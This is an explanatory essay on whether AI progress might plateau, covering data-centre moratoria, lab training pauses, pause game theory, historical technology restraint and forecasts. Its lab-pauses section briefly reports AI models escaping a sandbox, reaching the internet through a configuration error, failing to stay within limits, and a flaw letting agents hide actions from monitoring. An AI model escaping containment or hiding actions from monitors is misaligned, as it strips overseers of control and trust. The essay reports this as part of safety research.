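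The environmental pause lasted eight weeks, and one of the first permits afterwards went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. The separate pause on grid connections was still in force at the end of November, with the audit due on 10 December. Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections.

The consultancy Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) predicts that Hinojosa's moratorium would delay about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity if it lasted until September 2027. If the pauses went on for another year, the US would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Rystad expects the industry to add about 30 gigawatts a year between 2027 and 2030, so the difference is about three months of growth.

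Some of the other obstacles to building data centers are larger than local opposition. Rystad thinks slow construction will push nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. The Week's *Data centers* lists shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid capacity alongside local opposition, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term.

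New rules on cost may matter more than the moratoria because politicians in both parties support them. From January, Virginia will require large customers to commit to buying electricity for 14 years and to put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt as security, which could mean $750 million for a 500-megawatt data centre. A rich company can pay that, but a developer with no customer yet probably can't. Rules like these allow data centres to be built at a higher cost, which companies that expect to earn a lot from AI will pay.

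### Paying for consent

In October President Trump urged developers to pay the people around their projects a "dividend", and said that unpopular data centres became popular once a company struck a deal. Developers could afford this. Giving $10,000 to each of 10,000 households would cost $100 million, less than 1% of the maximum of $15 billion a year that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI to use its data centres.

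But the offers so far have had mixed results. The Western Journal's *'Pay the Community'* describes one in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, where a developer promised each eligible household $10,000 once its first building was ready for use, expected in late 2027. The $165 million package also included $7 million a year for the township. One neighbour called the offer a bribe, and residents won a court order that halted construction. In Frederick County, Maryland, the head of the county government turned down a $110 million package in September after a public outcry.

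Payment should work best when people object to something money can make up for, such as noise or a higher electricity bill. It works less well on people who think AI is dangerous, and an offer can make them more suspicious. But if a hundred communities could host a data centre, the developer needs only the one that will accept the smallest payment. AI could also make the developer's case, since it did well against professional campaigners in tests of persuasion.

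### Pauses inside the AI companies

OpenAI slowed its training in August after an unreleased model got out of its sandbox (the closed environment in which developers test a model), according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer.

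On 20 September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

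OpenAI's managers were willing to give up some revenue for safety when they paused. But they had paused to fix particular faults, and they resumed once they thought they had done so. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses that they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, and training continued, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

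In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed more lasting measures: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on its pace, and global cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

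The coordinated slowdown is the part that would limit AI growth, and neither company promised to slow down alone. Seven months earlier, in February, Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

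President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in September he got several technology leaders to sign a voluntary agreement to police themselves.

### Laws and unions

Few laws anywhere limit how capable a model may be. In 2026 New York introduced a year-long ban on data-centre projects larger than 50 megawatts, but companies can still build in other states. The European Union has some of the strictest rules on how companies use AI, for example in hiring and education, but in July it postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

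Unions have won limits on how particular employers use AI. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and under their new contract studios can't make them use AI. Dockworkers on the American east coast struck for three days in 2024 and kept fully automated machinery out of their ports under a six-year contract. Neither union tried to stop AI development, and American construction unions have generally welcomed data centres because their members build them.

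After AGI, office workers would have the strongest reason to strike, but their strike would do little damage because employers could replace them with copies of the AGI. A strike by the electricians and chip-factory staff that AI still needed could do enormous damage, but these workers would be in short supply and might be earning more than ever, so they would have less reason to strike. Office workers' power would probably come mostly from their votes.

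### Why refusal moves the work

Suppose two countries each decide whether to keep training stronger AI. The scores below are made up, and a higher score is better.

| | Country B pauses | Country B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Country A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by pausing. A does better by continuing either way, and B can reason the same way, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by pausing. When two companies in one country have this problem, their government can solve it by passing a law that binds both, but no authority can do that for the United States and China.

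Now suppose both governments become convinced that further training risks a disaster that would cost each country c points, no matter which of them caused it. With c at 2, if B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and only 2 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −2 by pausing and −1 by continuing. So each country wants to do whatever the other does. If p is the probability that the other side pauses, pausing is the better choice when

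p × c > 1.

At c = 2, each government has to be more than 50% confident that the other will pause. At c = 5, it needs only 20%. If c is 1 or less, no amount of confidence is enough. Fear therefore makes a joint pause possible, but each side still has to trust the other. (This assumes that two countries racing is no more dangerous than one training alone. If a second racer made a disaster much more likely, a frightened country might pause without waiting for its rival.)

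Verification can replace some of the trust. Go back to the original table, with no fear of disaster, and suppose B cheats on a joint pause. It gets 4 until A finds out and resumes training, then 1 for the rest of the period. If B stays undetected for a share s of the period, its average score is

4s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 + 3s,

which is higher than the 3 it would get by complying only if s is above two-thirds. In a ten-year pause, B would have to hide its training for more than six years and eight months. Inspectors who caught it within a year or two would remove its reason to cheat.

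This calculation assumes that A can catch up as soon as it resumes. If a two-year head start gave B a permanent advantage, inspectors would have to detect cheating within months. Large training runs would be relatively easy to spot because they use huge amounts of power and chips that few companies make. But a small team that found a more efficient algorithm on existing chips would be very hard to detect, and much of the growth after AGI might come from better software.

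Toby Ord thinks people give up on verification too soon. He points to the American bombers that crews cut up in the open so the other side could see from above that they were gone. Countries could do the same with AI chips by destroying equal amounts of computing capacity, or use physical inspections or chips that report their location. He also argues that racing is less attractive than it looks, because if the United States seemed close to a technology that could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong reason to attack first.

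### Competition between states

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition limits which technologies a society can reject in the long run. If a society rejects a powerful technology and its rivals adopt it, the rivals can conquer that society, outgrow it or push it into copying them. Over time, adopters make up more and more of the world, even if many people would have preferred to refuse the technology.

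Japan's rulers, for example, restricted guns for more than two centuries after 1600, while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few years Japan was buying modern weapons.

This kind of selection can be slow, though. Japan's restraint lasted far longer than ten years because no rival pressured it. Countries rarely conquer each other now, and a country that fell behind in AI might not suffer for it until more than a decade later. So Dafoe's argument is compatible with a ten-year plateau. However, leaders respond to competition before anyone has lost anything. Trump refuses to slow AI because he expects China would gain from a slowdown.

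Selection also has little effect on technologies that don't make a country richer or stronger. AI at or beyond the human level would make a country both, since it could run factories, write software and plan military operations. A government that refused it would notice the disadvantage much sooner than one that refused pet cloning.

### Technologies that people have held back

Human cloning is Ord's favourite example of lasting restraint. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Ord thinks moral norms explain this better than surveillance does, because most researchers don't want to do it. He adds that the intellectuals who supported eugenics a century ago would have been amazed that people learned how to alter future generations and then chose not to. The norm against altering future generations survived a breach in 2018,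 when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped to create gene-edited babies. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

There was also little incentive to break the norm against human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born alive out of 277 attempts, so cloning a person would have risked many deaths and deformities. It offered almost no profit, and no country feared that a rival would gain a military advantage from it. By contrast, companies already earn billions from AI, and many of the people who think it is bad for society use it every week. A norm against building stronger models would have to overcome those incentives, though a norm against one dangerous line of research would be easier to establish.

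Supersonic airliners disappeared mostly because they lost money. The United States banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land in 1973, and only two airlines ever flew Concorde regularly, from 1976 to 2003. The Soviet Union's rival aircraft carried passengers for about seven months. Governments built these planes out of national pride, but countries without them gave up nothing important. Hardly any airline had wanted to fly supersonic over American land in the half century before Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban in 2025.

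Several countries have turned away from nuclear power. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against switching on a reactor that was already finished, and it has never run. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. But Belgium's parliament voted in 2025 to repeal the law that would have ended nuclear power there, and China has kept building reactors.

Nuclear power is the best precedent for expecting refusal to cause a plateau. The world's reactors produced about 2,660 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2006 and almost the same amount in 2024, although there was no worldwide ban. Accidents, public opposition, stricter rules, expensive construction and cheap gas all contributed, and their effects are hard to separate. Local opposition to data centres could have a similar effect if it made building so slow and costly that investors lost interest.

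Refusing AI differs from refusing nuclear power because the substitutes are different. A country that closes its reactors can keep its electricity supply by burning gas or coal, or by importing power from a neighbour that still has reactors. Nothing would do an AGI's job more cheaply, except perhaps another AGI. A country that refuses to host data centres can still buy AI services from abroad, much as Austria buys electricity, so its people lose little and the refusal may last for decades. But data centres would then expand in other countries, so AI as a whole would not plateau.

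Biological weapons are a closer match in one respect, because they might have been useful in war and countries banned them anyway. But the 1972 treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme until the early 1990s. A treaty like this can reduce what countries do openly without stopping the country that cares most about winning.

### Ord's case for a moratorium

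Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence and prefers that word to "pause". He thinks a pause implies that work will restart automatically, whereas a moratorium stays in force until somebody makes a compelling case for lifting it. A moratorium could therefore help a plateau last, because opponents of AI would not have to win the argument again at every deadline.

Ord's first reason is risk. If superintelligence had even a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be about 80 million deaths, more than in the Second World War, and he thinks companies should need strong evidence of safety before imposing that risk on strangers. His second reason is legitimacy. He thinks that Silicon Valley, or the West, shouldn't make this decision before most of the world has seriously considered it, and that building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half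 of humanity wanted it.

The first reason depends on the 1% figure, which many researchers would put higher and others far lower. The second relies on a standard that no earlier technology has met, though Ord could reply that no earlier technology was comparable.

Ord hasn't settled on what kind of limit to set. It could be a ceiling on ability, a limit on how much ability can improve in a year, or a cap on how much computing companies devote to using AI for AI research. A ceiling just above AGI would by definition make the quality of AI's thinking plateau. A yearly limit would only slow its improvement, and a cap on computing would mainly weaken the feedback loop in which AI improves its own software.

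Ord acknowledges that a moratorium could backfire. Chips would pile up, several companies would reach the permitted limit, and all of them could race ahead as soon as it ended. He replies that governments could extend the restrictions to the few firms that make chip-making equipment, and that a long moratorium might become normal and discourage speculative investment, which would make it easier to keep. These replies are stronger for a moratorium that has already lasted several years than for one in its first year.

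He thinks agreement between the United States and China will become easier as AI improves, because leaders will be able to see the danger instead of having to imagine it. That would raise c in the payoff table. But the expected reward for winning could rise too, and agreement might then be no easier.

### A ban built on unemployment

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne call a future in which a lasting ban stops dangerous AI research a "cultural plateau". They suggest that accidents could build support for such a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that a suitable accident will happen. Companies can explain away a small accident as a fixable glitch, a very large one might come too late to help, and a dangerous system might behave well until it is too powerful to stop.

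They propose using mass unemployment instead. Job losses are hard to dismiss, they affect people who have never thought about AI safety, and unions already know how to organise across borders. Small businesses threatened by AI might join too. Governments would then freeze AI at a level where it could not take more jobs, which would incidentally protect people from more powerful systems.

The plan works only if automation comes as a sudden shock. When jobs disappear gradually, workers find new ones or blame themselves, and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that supporters of a ban might have to help automation along for a while and oppose measures that soften its effects. They consider this ethically dubious, but less so than allowing accidents, because people generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines.

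The paper discusses serious objections to its strategy. High unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, leave skilled people angry enough to misuse AI, and raise tensions between countries that would have to cooperate on a ban. Someone who had encouraged automation would also struggle to lead a workers' movement against it. In response, the paper proposes dividing the work between people who speed up automation and people who organise the backlash. It admits that the strategy might defeat itself if the public learned of it, and the strategy has already been published in a journal.

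Another objection is that unemployment will come too late, after AI has become dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will not keep paying for better models unless earlier ones earn money, so widespread automation should come first. That is plausible if AI improves steadily, but the argument fails if one company uses its AGI mainly to improve its own software. AI could then get far beyond the human level while most office workers still had their jobs.

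If the shock did come just after AGI, a plateau would be more likely, since people would still control the fabs, power stations and permits. But unemployed workers might ask for higher taxes on AI companies and an income for everyone rather than a ban. A government that relied on those taxes would have a reason to let AI keep growing.

### Two years or ten

The pauses of 2026 lasted from 11 days at OpenAI to about a year in some towns, and most applied only to new work. Even a two-year worldwide ban on training would probably delay AI by less than two years. If chip makers kept selling at the recent rate, the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.6-fold each year and be nearly seven times larger when the ban ended. Researchers would also have had two years to think about what to train next, and developers could go straight to much bigger models.

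A ten-year plateau would require every country able to build AGI to restrict chips and algorithms as well as training, and to keep doing so when its leaders changed. The United States holds five congressional elections in a decade and at least two for president. If a moratorium came up for review five times in ten years and had an 80% chance of surviving each time, its chance of lasting the decade would be 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. If China reviewed its own side of the agreement equally often, with the same independent odds, the chance that both sides held would be about 11%.

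If each side had a 95% chance of keeping the moratorium at each review, both would keep it through every review about 60% of the time. The outcomes of the reviews are unlikely to be independent, though. After six years, people would have formed habits and built careers that depended on the moratorium, while a collapse on one side would soon end it on the other. Whether refusal lasts depends largely on whether it becomes a norm, as with human cloning, or remains a policy that each new government reconsiders, as with nuclear power in Belgium.

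## What do forecasters expect?

Most published AI forecasts are about when AGI will arrive. They contain little information about what happens next, since someone who expects AGI in 2030 might also expect it to stay near the human level until 2045. Subtracting one median arrival date from another doesn't help much, because when two delays can each occasionally be very long, the median of the total is longer than the two medians added together. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who builds forecasting models at the AI Futures Project, said his median dates for two milestones were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

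### Odds of a fast rise

A few forecasters have estimated the gap directly. Lifland measures it from the automated coder, an AI that could replace all the coding staff of a leading AI company, to superintelligence. At virtually every mental task, the superintelligence's lead over the best human would be twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives, on his assumptions, a 26% chance of getting from one to the other within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the ways AI could speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He later told AXRP that his median was two years and his 80th percentile was ten years or a bit more.

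That leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that superintelligence takes longer than ten years. This could mean a ten-year plateau, or slow, steady progress that hasn't reached the threshold by then. The milestones also differ from DeepMind's. An automated coder might be poor at law or medicine, so it could arrive before AGI, and Lifland's definition of superintelligence requires beating individuals, not large groups of experts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, trusts the model's estimates of these speeds less than its estimates of arrival dates.

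In 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought, working with Tom Houlden, estimated how much progress better software could produce without extra chips once AI does all AI research. They gave about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, three years' worth is a 1,000-fold gain and ten years' worth is a ten-billion-fold gain.

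Genewein and colleagues doubt that collectives of AI systems will plateau near the human level, but they give no odds. They expect it to remain hard to predict when progress will level off and how capable AI will be by then. By the end of the decade, effective compute might grow a thousandfold if no major obstacles arise, or present methods might reach their limits.

They explain the difficulty in terms of two exponential trends: AI adds research effort, but each further advance requires more of it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that research effort doubles every year. If the effort needed for an advance grows 1.9-fold a year, progress will be 67% faster after ten years. If it grows 2.1-fold, progress will be 39% slower. Nobody can measure either rate accurately enough to know at the start which of these will happen.

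### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveyed researchers have expected a much slower rise than Lifland does. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers and conference participants to assume that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked for the probability that some machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of that point.

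Katja Grace and colleagues put a similar question to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They started from a higher level of capability, where machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions".

| Survey | People who answered the survey | Median chance within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
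| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 10% | 75% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 10% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 10% | 60% |

Each person in the two later surveys saw only some of the questions, so fewer people answered this one. None of the surveys asked about ten years. If the yearly chance stayed constant between the second year and the thirtieth, the medians would imply a chance between 24% and 38% by the tenth year, less than half of Lifland's figure.

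These survey answers deserve limited weight. In a 2023 survey that AI Futures Project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task and 2116 for machines being able to do every occupation. The two milestones should arrive at about the same time, so the 69-year gap probably means that many respondents hadn't thought about the subject for long. The surveys also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

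### Scenarios to 2030

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, looks ahead only to 2030. Wiggin, a law firm, quotes it as saying that progress "could slow or plateau" (perhaps for lack of data or energy), continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Another law firm, Trowers & Hamlins, says the panel took its four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) calls them Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates.

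The Northlines describes the first of these. AI in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but it still invents facts and needs detailed instructions and checking. Companies keep finding new uses for it, though its abilities hardly change. This plateau would come before AGI. In mathematics, AI was already well beyond this description by late 2026, so even a stall that started now would leave stronger AI than the OECD imagined.

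The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts five scenarios into three groups by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. In the scenarios where progress has slowed, AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks, which falls short of AGI.

The OECD considers all four of its scenarios plausible. This is useful to governments that have to prepare for each of them, but nobody can score it as a forecast because it is consistent with whatever happens.

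### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody has a track record of forecasting the years after AGI. Some AI abilities have arrived sooner than these forecasters predicted, and others later.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, when their model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. By December, their new model had moved the median to about 2032, and they attributed more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. The old model had not properly allowed for software research getting harder, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The new model also predicts slower progress after that milestone, with a 38% chance of matching the old median speed. When the group compared *AI 2027* with events in 2026, it judged that real progress had been 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.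 That is quite accurate for a detailed story about a fast-moving field, though the group was assessing its own forecast.

Some forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050 for AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson's later model originally put AGI in 2040, but with newer data on computing and algorithms the estimate is the late 2020s or early 2030s. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

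In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, the organization's director, Jaime Sevilla, predicted that AI would have done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030. OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, more than three years before 2030. Errors like this are a reason to doubt confident claims that AI can't do something soon, but they mostly involve tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest.

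### Why the answers differ

A single assumption can move a forecast by decades. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable numbers. One of them sets whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do is easier or harder than the last. Changing that number could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

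The most important number for the period after full automation is how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, about the ratio behind *AI 2027*, ten doublings take under ten months. If each takes 20% longer, ten doublings take six and a half years.

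The second ratio is the newer model's median when only AI's judgment about research improves, so Lifland's typical case has the diminishing returns Thorstad expects. Lifland still gets a fast rise in many runs, because the doublings speed up in 38% of simulations and chips and coding also keep improving.

Toby Ord's arguments suggest a slower rise in AI capability, though he has published no comparable odds for the years after AGI. He and Lifland differ on three points.

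The first is computing. Lifland expects its growth to slow a lot in the 2030s, but in his model the number of chips still grows during the rise to superintelligence. Ord expects the contribution of extra computing to halve sooner, as companies come to rely on longer thinking. One of the AI Futures modellers has replied that longer thinking can't replace a better model on hard tasks. On METR's tests, GPT-4o got no further than tasks of about ten minutes, however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 managed tasks of over two hours.

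Sevilla and Edelman took a position between the two. They expected growth in the largest training runs to fall from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold, because developers won't want to wait much longer than six months for a run to finish. They still forecast economic growth of 10% a year by 2035, and said their method stops working around 2040.

Ord and Lifland also disagree about research. Ord thinks a new way of turning computing into ability might appear. Lifland's model assumes a steady flow of such improvements, which AI speeds up as it gets better at choosing experiments. He told AXRP that hardly anyone had publicly studied how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments. Early results from one 2026 evaluation suggested that a leading model matched human experts on research choices that can be checked, and he raised his estimate slightly.

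Politics explains the rest of the difference. The AI Futures forecasters decided in 2026 to give odds that assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Ord wants a moratorium and thinks the United States and China could agree on one, so both forecasts could be right. If there were a 20% chance of a moratorium that held for ten years, Lifland's 80% chance of superintelligence within ten years would fall to 64%.

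### How limits combine

A limit slows progress only if AI reaches it before something removes it, and only while no other limit is tighter. If there is enough memory for the number of chips in the world to double each year, and enough electricity for it to triple, electricity doesn't slow growth. If memory then becomes plentiful, the number of chips can only triple each year, because electricity becomes the limit. Similarly, human control over chip factories can slow progress only if people use it before robots can run the factories.

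Davidson and Houlden's model includes an upper limit on software efficiency, and the limit's effect depends on when progress reaches it. When someone removed the limit, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from about 20% to about 60%, but the chance of three years' progress hardly changed. Ten years' progress is a ten billion-fold gain, which is close to the trillionfold gain that Forethought thinks software could still provide, while three years' progress is only a thousandfold gain.

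Several weak limits together can slow growth in computing more than one strong limit. If investment in computing stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates, effective compute would still rise 4.5-fold a year. If all three instead kept growing, but the yearly gains fell from 1.5-fold to 1.3-fold for chips, from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold for investment and from threefold to twofold for algorithms, effective compute would rise only 3.9-fold a year. After ten years, it would be about a quarter of what it would be with flat investment. It would still have grown about 800,000-fold, so growth in computing would have slowed but not stopped.

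Small changes matter more near a threshold. In Burtsev's formula, the earlier made-up figures of 30%, 50% and 10% gave an R of 1.5, well above the threshold of 1. Changing them to 25%, 45% and 12% lowers R to 0.94, so the effects of each improvement die away. Any one of these changes alone would leave R at 1.25 or more.

The chance of a plateau also grows with the number of possible limits. If five independent limits each had a 10% chance of causing a plateau, the chance that at least one did so would be 41%. But real limits are linked. A war over Taiwan would both cut the supply of chips and frighten investors, and an AI good enough to improve chip factories might also find ways to train on less data. If each limit still had a 10% chance, links like these would bring the total below 41%, because the limits would tend to take effect or be overcome together.
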